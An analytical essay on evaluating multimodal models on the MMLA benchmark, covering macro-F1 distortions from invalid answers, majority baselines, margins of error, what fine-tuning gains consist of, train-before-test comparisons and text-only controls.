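Suppose a counselling test has 100 client utterances, of which 64 are neutral, 25 lean towards change and 11 lean against it. A program that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 64%. For "neutral", its precision is 0.64, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.78. For the other two labels, its F1 is zero. Weighted F1 is therefore 0.64 × 0.78, or 50%, and macro-F1 is 0.78 / 3, or 26%. Of the three scores, only macro-F1 reflects how poor the program is, because it gives each label equal weight.

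### When an extra label enters the average

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, which appears in MMLA's results for MOSI, where the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative". Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video-72B's accuracy only from 86.4% to 87.8%, but it raised macro-F1 from 57.7% to 87.8%. Other zero-shot results on MOSI show the same gap between the two scores.

| Model, zero-shot on MOSI | Accuracy (%) | Weighted F1 (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
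|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 88.5 | 88.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 86.4 | 86.5 | 57.7 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 79.7 | 79.4 | 79.5 |

For both LLaVA models, macro-F1 is almost exactly two thirds of weighted F1. This would happen if each model gave at least one answer outside the list, such as "neutral", and the scoring program counted it as a third label. No clip has that gold label, so its F1 is zero, and macro-F1 becomes the sum of the two real labels' F1 scores divided by three. Weighted F1 hardly changes, because a label with no clips has no weight. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this explanation, which is inferred from their tables, but it fits the numbers closely.

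The sarcasm results allow an even more exact check. On MUStARD's 138 clips, half of which are sarcastic, Qwen2-0.5B scores 50.00% for accuracy, 33.33% for macro recall and 16.79% for macro precision. These are the exact scores of a model that gives the same permitted answer 137 times and an invalid answer once. Its recall is 1 for one label and zero for the other two, which averages 33.33%. Its precision for the repeated label is 69/137, and a third of that is 16.79%.

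A single answer outside the permitted labels can therefore lower a model's macro-F1 by a third on a two-label task, and a hundred such answers would add no further penalty of this kind. The effect is large enough to reverse rankings. LLaVA-OV-72B is almost nine points more accurate than VideoLLaMA2-7B on MOSI, but about 20 points behind on macro-F1. GPT-4o avoids the penalty because of its revised prompt. Most of LLaVA-Video-72B's 30-point gain in macro-F1 thus comes from keeping more closely to the permitted labels, not from understanding the speakers' opinions better. Averaging over the permitted labels only, and reporting the number of invalid answers separately, would remove the problem.

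### The score for always saying "neutral"

In MMLA's zero-shot test on Anno-MI's client talk, Qwen2-0.5B scored 57.0%, far above GPT-4o's 32.9%, but both probably did worse than a majority baseline, a program that always gives the most common label. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues found in *Anno-MI* that 64% of client utterances were neutral in good counselling sessions and 68% in bad ones, largely because clients often say little more than "Mhmm". Good sessions supply 91% of the dataset's utterances, so a program that always answers "neutral" would score about 64%, though the share in MMLA's test split may differ by a few points.

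Recall helps to explain GPT-4o's low score. Accuracy is the average of the three labels' recalls, weighted by how common each label is. GPT-4o's unweighted average is 42.8%, well above its accuracy, so it did worse on the more common labels. It seems to have labelled many remarks as leaning for or against change when the experts considered them neutral.

An invalid answer probably lowered Qwen2-0.5B's macro recall to 27.6% by adding an extra label to the average. Without that label, it would be 36.8%, slightly above the 33.3% a model would get by always giving the same answer. GPT-4o was therefore somewhat better at telling the three kinds of talk apart, even though its accuracy was 24 points lower than Qwen2-0.5B's.

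After fine-tuning, all eight multimodal models scored between 64.5% and 67.7% accuracy on client talk, barely above the 64% that a program would get by always answering "neutral". Their macro-F1 ranged from 48.7% to 59.7%, compared with 26% for that program, because they had learned to detect some change and sustain talk. But they also mislabelled enough neutral remarks to cancel much of the benefit in accuracy.

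MELD's emotion test has the same imbalance. About 48% of its clips are neutral, so always answering "neutral" gives an accuracy of 48% but a macro-F1 of only 9%. Several models tested zero-shot in MMLA had an accuracy of 38% to 42%, below this baseline, but a macro-F1 of 30% to 35%. They recognised a range of emotions but labelled too many clips as emotional. The fine-tuned multimodal models had an accuracy of 60.7% to 68.8%, which is 13 to 21 points above the baseline.

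Even on a balanced test, an accuracy score can fail to show that a model nearly always gives the same answer. GPT-4o scored 55.1% on sarcasm, and its precision and recall fit only one pattern of answers, in which it gave one label to 129 of the 138 clips and the other label to nine, eight of them correctly. GPT-4o may have recognised a few clear cases and otherwise given a default answer.

### Margins of error

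A test set is a sample of the clips that researchers could have used, and a different sample would give a different score. If a model's accuracy is p on n clips, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, a model's score will be within 1.96 standard errors of the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar clips. The table gives this margin for the best-scoring trained models in MMLA on five sets of clips. The figure for MIntRec is from instruction tuning, and the others are from separate fine-tuning.

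| Test set | Clips or answers | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | 138 | 74.6 | ± 7.3 |
| MIntRec | 445 | 86.3 | ± 3.2 |
| MIntRec2.0 | 2,033 | 67.4 | ± 2.0 |
| MELD, emotion | 2,610 | 68.8 | ± 1.8 |
| All tasks | 15,741 | 69.2 | ± 0.7 |

On MUStARD, the margin grows to more than eight points for scores near 50%, so GPT-4o's 55.1% can't be distinguished from the 50% that guessing would give.

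When two models are tested on the same clips, the difference between their scores depends only on the clips that one gets right and the other gets wrong. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL-72B got ten more sarcasm clips right than Qwen2-VL-7B. If the larger model alone was right on 18 clips and the smaller model alone on 8, the standard error of the difference would be √26, or about 5 clips, and a lead of ten would be unlikely to be luck. If the counts were 30 and 20, the standard error would be about 7 clips, and the same lead would be unconvincing. Readers can make this calculation when a benchmark publishes every model's answers, but not from a table of accuracies alone.

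The uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives, because the formula treats every clip as independent. Anno-MI's 1,129 client test utterances come from at most 133 conversations, and a model that misreads one evasive client may get twenty of that client's remarks wrong. A better method is to resample whole conversations and measure how much the score varies.

Scores also vary with the random starting point of each training run. In the 2022 MIntRec study, Zhang and colleagues averaged each network's score over ten runs with different starting points. MMLA gives one score per trained model, perhaps because training a 72B model ten times would be very expensive. Averaging over runs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from a small test set, though. In the 2022 study, the best fusion network beat text alone by 1.8 points, or about eight clips, and all ten runs were tested on the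 same 445 clips.

*Mitigating Multimodal Inconsistency via Cognitive Dual-Pathway Reasoning for Intent Recognition* (2026) still compares its system with eight others on MIntRec, using accuracy, F1 and weighted F1. When many teams test on the same 445 clips and publish their best results, some of the progress will come from systems that happen to suit those clips. MIntRec2.0, which the paper also uses, is less vulnerable to this problem because its test set is over four times as large.

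### The comparison with human performance

Qwen2-VL-72B scored 86.3% on MIntRec, above the human score of 85.5%. The human score comes from the 2022 study and is the average for two annotators who had not helped to create the gold labels. They studied the labelled training and validation clips, then labelled the test set. The model got 384 of the 445 test clips right, and the annotators averaged 380.5.

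That lead is far too small to show that the model is better. Even if the model had been right on every clip that the people got right, plus four more, the result would be about as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin, a one-in-sixteen chance. The people were almost certainly right on some clips that the model missed, which makes the lead even weaker evidence. Two people are also a small sample, and a different pair might easily have scored two points higher or lower.

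The model's lead over the people also depends on the measure. It shrinks to 85.2% against 85.1% in macro-F1, and the people are ahead in macro recall, 85.7% to 84.6%. The model's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from the more common intents.

The model's score of 86.3% is also the highest of the 23 MIntRec results in MMLA's tables from fine-tuned or instruction-tuned models. The best of 23 scores is likely to be partly due to good luck, whereas the human score is an average. The next highest result was 84.0%, below the human score.

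Human accuracy isn't an upper limit. In the 2022 study, people scored an F1 of 87.2% on "agree", and a network trained only on the transcripts scored 94.3%. People have no trouble understanding "yeah", so the network had probably learned which short replies the original annotators tended to label "agree". On "taunt", people scored 65.6% and the network 15.5%. An average across intents can therefore combine a small human disadvantage on labelling conventions with a large human advantage on harder intents.

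On *MIntRec2.0*, people reached 71% after seeing only 7% of the training data. The best model in MMLA scored 67.4% after training on all of it. The gap is nearly twice the margin of error for the model's score. People scored 85.5% on the first dataset and 71% on the second, but these scores don't show how much harder the second is for people, because the annotators had much less chance to learn its labels.

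### What goes into an average

MMLA's headline averages pool all the test items. MELD, which is drawn from *Friends*, and IEMOCAP, a set of acted dialogues, each appear twice and together supply 52% of the items. A model that does well on these two datasets has a large advantage regardless of how it performs on sarcasm, which makes up less than 1% of the items.

Giving each of the twelve tasks equal weight raises Qwen2-VL-72B's fine-tuned average from 69.2% to 71.9%, because several of the smaller test sets are among the easier ones. Neither weighting is the single correct choice, since weighting by number of answers gives a more stable average, while equal weighting comes closer to measuring six different aspects of an utterance. But equal weighting also gives MUStARD's 138 clips a twelfth of the total, so a chance gain of seven points on sarcasm would raise the average by 0.6 points, more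 than the difference between many neighbouring models in MMLA's ranking.

The number of labels causes another difficulty, because 50% means guessing on a two-label task and considerable skill on a thirty-label one. One remedy is to measure how much of the distance between the majority baseline and a perfect score a model covers:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

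This is the same calculation as kappa, with the baseline in place of chance agreement. The table applies it to fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-72B. The baselines for Anno-MI come from the whole dataset, so its two rows are approximate.

| Task | Majority baseline (%) | Accuracy (%) | Adjusted score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anno-MI, therapist | 33 | 77.6 | 67 |
| MUStARD, sarcasm | 50 | 74.6 | 49 |
| MELD, emotion | 48 | 68.8 | 40 |
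| Anno-MI, client | 64 | 65.5 | 4 |

The adjusted scores range from 67% to 4%, although the accuracies lie within about 12 points of each other and suggest that the model is fairly good at everything. Results on client talk look especially poor, partly because accuracy gives little credit for finding the rarer labels and partly because the experts agreed only moderately about what the clients meant.

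## What the gain from fine-tuning is made of

LLaVA-OneVision-72B (LLaVA-OV-72B in the tables) gave the right intent for 62.9% of MIntRec's test clips before fine-tuning and 84.0% after fine-tuning on clips from the same sitcom, a gain of 21 points. Training could have taught the model what an answer should look like, how often each label occurs, how the annotators distinguished similar labels, how the show's characters behave, and how to infer people's intent from their words and faces. All of these raise the score, but most would be of little use with people outside the dataset.

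### Keeping to the permitted answers

A model that answers "sarcastic remark" when the listed label is "taunt" gets no credit, and fine-tuning quickly stops such answers. MiniCPM's results on MOSI suggest that this can account for much of the gain. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 79.7% to 84.3%, or 31 more clips correct, but its precision, averaged over "positive" and "negative", was 86.4% before training and 85.8% after. So when MiniCPM chose one of the two permitted labels, it was right about as often before training as after.

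These figures imply that the model, before fine-tuning, gave an answer that was not on the list, probably "neutral", for about 50 of the 686 clips. If it had guessed from the list on those clips, it would have scored about 83.5%, so nearly all of its gain on MOSI may come from learning to give only listed answers.

Testers can prevent invalid answers by letting the model choose, at each step, only among tokens that continue a permitted label. Any remaining gain from fine-tuning then has another cause.

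### How often each label occurs

Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-Video-72B's score on MELD's emotion test by 20.4 points and Qwen2-VL-72B's by only 5.6, but much of LLaVA-Video's larger gain came from learning how common "neutral" is. Before training, its accuracy was 23 points lower than Qwen2-VL's, mainly because it labelled too many neutral clips as emotional. It was probably about as good at telling emotions apart, since its macro recall (the share of each emotion's clips that it identified correctly, averaged across emotions) was 42.7%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2-VL.

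The most extreme case is LLaVA-OV-7B on the talk of counselling clients. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 16.6% to 65.3%, the largest gain of any multimodal model on any MMLA task. But always answering "neutral" would score about 64%, which is already 47 points above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. The model did learn more than to give the majority answer, because its macro recall rose from 32.6% to 56.6%, while always answering "neutral" would score 33.3%.

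To isolate this component, testers can correct the untrained model's probabilities using only the label frequencies in the training set:

$$P'(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

Here P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y for clip x, π<sub>model</sub>(y) is the average probability it gives that label over many clips, and π<sub>train</sub>(y) is the label's share of the training set. The table shows the correction applied to an invented remark by a counselling client.

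| Label | Model's probability | Model's average | Share of training set | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| neutral | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| sustain | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

This correction switches the answer from "change" to "neutral", although the model has learned nothing about the remark. If the correction recovers most of the fine-tuning gain on a dataset, most of that gain came from label frequencies.

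### Where the annotators drew the line

If a shop assistant in a sitcom watches a colleague reverse into a bollard and calls out, "Nice parking," reasonable people could label this a taunt or a joke. MIntRec's annotators had definitions and typical examples of each label, while before fine-tuning the model had only the label names. Fine-tuning gave it 1,334 labelled clips, an average of 67 per intent, from which it could learn how these annotators usually labelled friendly mockery.

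Testers could put the annotators' definitions in the prompt, along with a few examples of the hardest distinctions. They could also rescore the existing answers with similar labels merged, for instance by counting "happy" and "excited" as one emotion on IEMOCAP. If the zero-shot model had recognised the positive emotion but chosen the wrong label, its score would rise sharply and the fine-tuned model's score would rise much less.

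Merging labels requires no new runs, but it can hide a real difference in ability. For example, the score on a merged label wouldn't show whether a model can tell a friendly joke from a cruel taunt, which is an important skill.

### Familiar shows and speakers

The training and test clips in MIntRec share a cast, as do those in MELD, which all come from *Friends*. So a model can learn that one character is nearly always sarcastic and recognise him by his face, name tag or a favourite phrase.

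Ten actors recorded IEMOCAP in five sessions, a different pair in each. Holding out one session would keep the test speakers out of training. MMLA's emotion test has 22% of the utterances, which is consistent with holding out one session. But the dialogue-act tests for both IEMOCAP and MELD contain exactly a fifth of the labelled utterances, rounded up, as a random split would produce. If the split was random, the same actors appear in both the training and test sets, and a line of dialogue may be in the training set while the reply to it is in the test set.

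The control is to test on speakers and shows absent from training. MMLA's existing data would allow this for dialogue acts, because the same research team labelled MELD and IEMOCAP with the same twelve acts. A model could be trained on one and tested on the other. The labelling conventions would stay roughly the same while the cast, scripts and acting style changed. MIntRec alone doesn't allow such a test because it has only one series.

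### Better use of social cues

A model may also learn something general, such as that people who compliment someone while looking away often don't mean it. This should help it with new speakers in other footage. Researchers can test for this by fine-tuning a model on one dataset and measuring how much its score improves on another with different speakers and annotators.

Poor transfer would be hard to interpret, because the second team of annotators may have drawn the boundaries between labels differently. The result is easier to interpret for tasks whose labels most people understand in the same way, such as "sarcastic" and "sincere". Even successful transfer wouldn't show that the model had learned to use facial expressions, since MMLA's four text-only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters each gained at least 13 points from fine-tuning without any video.

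Researchers could combine these controls by adding one kind of help at a time. The scores below are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Label list only | 50 | – |
| Output restricted to the list | 53 | 3 |
| Label frequencies corrected as well | 57 | 4 |
| Definitions and a few examples as well | 61 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned on other shows and speakers | 64 | 3 |
| Fine-tuned on the same shows | 69 | 5 |

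In this case, at most 3 of the 19 points would be good evidence of a skill that carries over to new people. The size of each step also depends on the order of the steps. A model can learn from the definitions that most remarks are neutral, so if testers added the definitions before correcting the frequencies, the correction would contribute less. MMLA reports only the first and last rows of such a table, so its gains can't be divided this precisely.

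### Why MIntRec improved and MOSI hardly did

The gains still differ enough between datasets to support or weaken some explanations. The table gives the results for LLaVA-OV-72B. The last column is the gain divided by the model's error rate before fine-tuning.

| Task | Labels | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anno-MI, client | 3 | 44.3 | 67.7 | 23.4 | 42 |
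| MIntRec2.0, intent | 30 | 43.8 | 66.0 | 22.2 | 40 |
| MIntRec, intent | 20 | 62.9 | 84.0 | 21.1 | 57 |
| IEMOCAP, dialogue act | 12 | 52.7 | 73.6 | 20.9 | 44 |
| MELD, emotion | 7 | 41.3 | 61.0 | 19.7 | 34 |
| IEMOCAP, emotion | 6 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 18.1 | 32 |
| Anno-MI, therapist | 4 | 61.8 | 77.8 | 16.0 | 42 |
| UR-FUNNY, humour | 2 | 63.7 | 77.2 | 13.5 | 37 |
| MELD, dialogue act | 12 | 49.0 | 61.3 | 12.3 | 24 |
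| MUStARD, sarcasm | 2 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 11.6 | 28 |
| CH-SIMS v2.0, sentiment | 3 | 65.3 | 72.3 | 7.0 | 20 |
| MOSI, sentiment | 2 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 0.4 | 4 |

The number of labels may contribute to the gain, since twenty intents are easier to confuse than two sentiments, but it can't be the main reason. The largest gain came on client talk, which has only three labels, and the model gained more than 11 points on both humour and sarcasm, which have two each.

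MOSI also left less room to improve, because the untrained model was already right on 88.5% of the clips. Even so, accuracy would have risen by 6.6 points if fine-tuning had removed the same share of errors as on MIntRec, but the fine-tuned model got only three more clips right.

This calculation assumes that a score of 100% is possible, which is probably not true of MOSI, because clips rated just above and just below zero have opposite labels. LLaVA-OV-7B, a tenth of the size, reached the same 88.9% after fine-tuning, and no separately fine-tuned model in MMLA did better. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score from 88.1% to 87.0%. LLaVA-OV-72B may therefore have been close to the highest score such models can reach on these clips even before fine-tuning.

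Label conventions fit the pattern well. Annotators use "positive" and "negative" with nearly their ordinary meanings, while the meanings of "taunt", "sustain" and "neutral" depend on a guidebook. CH-SIMS v2.0 also tests sentiment but adds "neutral", so a model has to learn how mild a remark must be to count as neutral. Fine-tuning added 7.0 points there. The comparison isn't clean, because the CH-SIMS clips are in Chinese and come from television and films.

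Familiar speakers are another possible cause. MIntRec's training and test sets share the same cast, while MOSI's clips show people giving their opinions on YouTube, and most of these people probably don't appear in both sets. On present evidence, conventions and a low ceiling on MOSI explain the contrast best.

### Two unequal conditions

MMLA uses the same prompt, test clips and scoring before and after fine-tuning, but much else differs. The untrained models saw no labelled examples, while the fine-tuned models learned from thousands on most tasks, often many times over. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, was allowed up to 60 passes through MIntRec's training set, or about 80,000 labelled examples counting repeats.

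The MMLA team also chose training settings separately for many of the fine-tuned models and used the validation set to decide which version to test. The zero-shot models had one fixed prompt, even though changing one word in a prompt can move a score by several points. The team revised the prompt only in response to GPT-4o's refusals. A fairer test would use the same validation set to choose the best of, say, ten prompts for each zero-shot model.

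Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose. The fine-tuning gain measures what the labels and the tuning achieve together, which is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for labels. But it is a poor measure of how much better the trained model understands people.

Earlier exposure to the task raises the zero-shot score and so shrinks the gain from fine-tuning. This effect is harder to account for, because developers rarely publish how much exposure a model has had.

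### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this problem undermines comparisons between models in general. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test when preparing a model's training data, such as adding question-and-answer examples to the general training data or choosing the mixture of texts that gives the best benchmark results. This doesn't require seeing any test questions, and they don't regard it as cheating. But one model may outscore another only because it was trained more for that kind of test.

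They tested 56 language models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unrelated to MMLA) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers began to describe such practices at about that time. Then they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

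A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computing used for its general training, and r is the accuracy of guessing. Accuracy stays at r when C is below the threshold c<sub>e</sub> and rises at a rate α above it. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same C. ε is random error.

The newer models had an advantage of about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. All the models had five worked examples in the prompt, so a few examples weren't enough to remove that advantage.

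The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage became small and statistically insignificant.

This result could mean that the newer models' advantage came only from extra training on the task, or that so much fine-tuning hid a real difference. To see whether extra training could produce the gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data and compared them with the originals. The copies had an advantage similar to that of the newer models, and it disappeared when both groups received further training on the same data. Training on the task is therefore enough to produce a gap of this size.

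The team also changed the form of the questions. ARC, a test of school science, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which testers don't give the model a list of options but check which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. They had a large one when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, and fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions removed it. The newer models' advantage on MMLU also disappeared when the team switched that test to the cloze format.

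The change of format is the strongest part of the argument, because it removed the gap on MMLU without any fine-tuning that could have hidden a difference. Memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation, since a model that remembered the answers should have done well in either format. The newer models' advantage seems to have come mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from knowing more.

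The case is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematical problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the form of the test, so some of the newer models' 19-point advantage could have been real mathematical ability that the older models then acquired. The same problem applies to emotion and intent, because training on thousands of labelled sitcom clips could teach a model both the form of the test and the skill.

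Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same, sufficient fine-tuning on task data before comparing them. When they did this with 56 models, the average model moved 7.7 places in the ranking on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved 21 places. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families had looked very different before this fine-tuning, but after it they improved at much the same rate as compute increased.

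A very low score before fine-tuning also proved to be weaker evidence that a model lacked ability. Before fine-tuning, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training used about 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, that threshold fell about seventeenfold, to around 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, and small models that had seemed unable to do the task could do some of it. The same effect may explain part of Qwen2-0.5B's rise from 22.1% to about 62.8% on MMLA.

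### Rankings after equal preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined whether equal preparation also makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. They fine-tuned 61 models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, separately on each of 24 benchmarks. They trained each model for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, and used a validation set to choose which version to test.

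They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without fine-tuning, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With fine-tuning, it was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics tests agreed only moderately without fine-tuning, and their tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84 with it.

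Fine-tuning could in principle produce such agreement artificially, by ranking models on how easily they can be fine-tuned. To check this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt measured how well each model predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models with only general training, rankings on this measure before fine-tuning agreed closely with benchmark rankings afterwards (0.78), so giving models the same fine-tuning seems to reveal a difference that already existed. The agreement was much weaker (0.51) for models that had already been instruction-tuned, as most chat models have.

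MMLA unintentionally applied something like this remedy. For the ten models whose averages before and after separate fine-tuning appear earlier, Kendall's tau between the zero-shot and fine-tuned rankings is only about 0.1. The zero-shot ranking would therefore have been almost no help in choosing which of these ten to fine-tune.

The fine-tuned ranking isn't fully reliable either, because many of the differences between models are under a point and the models had different training settings. The experiments on equal preparation also used only text. Multimodal models may have differences that fine-tuning doesn't remove, such as how much facial detail their vision encoders pass on.

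The remedy is often unavailable for closed models because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt consider this the providers' fault, not a flaw in the method. They may be right, but a tester who wants to compare Gemini with an open model still has only the zero-shot scores. Many benchmarks also lack training data, which is expensive to create for video.

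Testing models after equal preparation also doesn't measure the performance that people who never fine-tune will get. A counselling service that sends clips to a commercial model with a short instruction will get the model's performance without fine-tuning, including invalid answers and misplaced label boundaries. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt accept this and propose equal preparation as an addition to ordinary testing, which still shows how a model will perform as it stands.

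Fine-tuning every model on the same data doesn't make a dataset a better test of understanding. If sarcastic lines in the training clips tend to come from one character, every fine-tuned model can learn to associate that character with sarcasm. The comparison is then fair, but it may partly measure which model learns that association best.

### Teaching an ability or bringing it out

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning teaches a model new abilities or brings out ones it already has. If it mostly brings them out, LLaVA-OV-72B's fine-tuned score of 84.0% on recognising intents in *Superstore* is a better estimate of its original ability than its zero-shot score of 62.9%. If fine-tuning mostly teaches new abilities, the zero-shot score is the better estimate.

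An influential 2023 study by Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has from general training. The study used artificial tasks that follow exact procedures, according to *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026). Jain and colleagues removed parts of the networks and tested what information the remaining numbers carried. Artificial tasks make it easier to know what a model could do before fine-tuning, but recognising a taunt in a sitcom does not follow an exact procedure.

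Later work that Li and colleagues review is mostly consistent with this. Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning can strengthen the mechanism a model already uses to keep track of objects in a text, without building a new one. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) showed that changing a small share of a model's parameters can work as well as changing all of them. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training models on mathematics mainly rearranged the connections between parts that were already in use. This last result is harder to place in the dispute, because a new combination of old parts could reasonably count as a new ability.

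Li and colleagues compared what changes most during fine-tuning with what matters most for the task. They trained all the parameters of four text-only models, the largest with 7 billion, on sentiment, question answering and translation. A language model processes text in layers, each with "attention heads" that determine which earlier words influence the current one. The team measured how far each layer's attention patterns shifted during training.

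To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers corrupted the input and estimated the effect on the answer. For sentiment, they masked the most revealing words, such as "dull" in "a dull film". They then traced which connections in the network carried the missing information. The 400 most important connections preserved at least 90% of the original performance. The parts they linked were concentrated in certain layers, which were largely not the ones that had changed most.

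The size of a change inside a model is a poor guide to what the model has learned. A layer may change a lot because it is learning the form of the answer, while an older layer that hardly changes contributes most to getting the answer right.

Li and colleagues also took a provisional answer from each layer, as though it were the last layer. These answers improved mainly in the later layers, which they interpret as a sign that fine-tuning doesn't change a model's core abilities. This evidence is limited because the method only detects information in a form that the model's final step can use. An early layer could learn something useful and pass it on in a form that the method misses.

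Their results also suggest that a skill learned in one task may not carry over to others. Models used many of the same parts for different tasks, but training on one task didn't improve performance on a different kind of task, and sometimes made it worse. Sarcasm and intent recognition may likewise depend on the same parts of a multimodal model without training on either one improving the other.

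The gain from fine-tuning on MMLA probably combines new learning with better use of abilities the model already had. A model has to learn from fine-tuning where MIntRec's five annotators drew the line between a taunt and a joke, but it may well be able to detect mockery beforehand. Iyer and colleagues' work on Reddit comments supports this, because their models grouped comments by emotion internally even when they couldn't produce the permitted words.

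The older models fine-tuned in MMLA seem to have lacked some ability to recognise sarcasm that fine-tuning didn't supply. The best of them scored 74.6% on MUStARD's clips, while Gemini-3.0-Pro, without task-specific training, scored 85.6% on a larger set from the same dataset. The comparison is rough because Gemini also takes audio input and may have been trained on the scripts. But if the older models had already been able to recognise sarcasm that well from silent video and text, fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled clips should have brought out more of that ability.

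A learning curve would give more direct evidence. Researchers could fine-tune the same model on 20, 100, 500 and all 1,334 of MIntRec's training clips, and test each version on both *Superstore* and an unfamiliar series. A model that reached most of its final score on both after 100 clips would probably have had the ability already, since five examples of each intent are too few to learn it from scratch. If the score kept rising on *Superstore* but not on the other series, the model would mainly be learning about *Superstore* from the later clips.

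## Whether the answers depend on the face and the voice

The text-only models in MMLA improved greatly with fine-tuning. A multimodal model could learn the same things from the words, so its score wouldn't show whether it had used the video. To find out, researchers run a text-only control, in which they withhold the picture and sound and measure how much the score drops.

### Two ways to withhold the clip

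The simpler control uses a model that has not been fine-tuned for the task. Testers give it the question and the answer options, or the transcript and the label set, but no video. If it does well, it must be relying on general knowledge or on clues in the wording. This control takes little work, but it finds only the shortcuts that the model can already use.

The other control is to fine-tune and test a model without the clips. Suppose the right answer in a benchmark is usually the longest option. A model has no basis for favoring long answers before fine-tuning, but after a few hundred examples it will have learned to choose them, and its score will rise even though it has never received a clip. A model fine-tuned with the clips can learn the same pattern, so interpreting a gain from fine-tuning requires this control.

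Such controls are older than multimodal language models. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trace them to VQA, a dataset of questions about pictures, whose creators also reported scores for systems that saw only the question. Similarly, in natural language inference, where a system judges whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers that read only the second sentence scored well above the majority baseline.

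A high text-only score means different things in different benchmarks. In MMLA, the transcript is legitimate evidence. "Thank you so much" usually shows that the speaker is thanking someone, so a correct answer without the video doesn't indicate a flaw in the dataset. The text-only control there measures how much the video adds to the transcript. In IntentBench, a text-only model gets the question and its options but no transcript, so it shouldn't have enough evidence to answer.

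### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut. The first is general knowledge. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" without looking because most refrigerators are about the same height. The second kind exists only in a particular benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench, a test on still images, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention them.

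An untrained model can't know these regularities, and many benchmarks come without a training set from which it could learn them. The Test-set Stress-Test gets round this by training on the test set itself, using a standard procedure called cross-validation:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five groups.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and gold answers of four groups.
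3. Test it on the fifth group, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each group has served once as the test.

Every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the gold option. The gain over the same model's zero-shot score measures what it learned from the other test questions. Designers can also use the scores of individual questions to decide which ones to rewrite or remove. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

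| Benchmark | Zero-shot, no picture (%) | After training on other test questions (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

MMStar is designed to require the picture, and an untrained text-only model scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same model scores 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so both benchmarks would pass a check that used only the untrained model. Training the model raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions, which reveals a weakness that this check misses.

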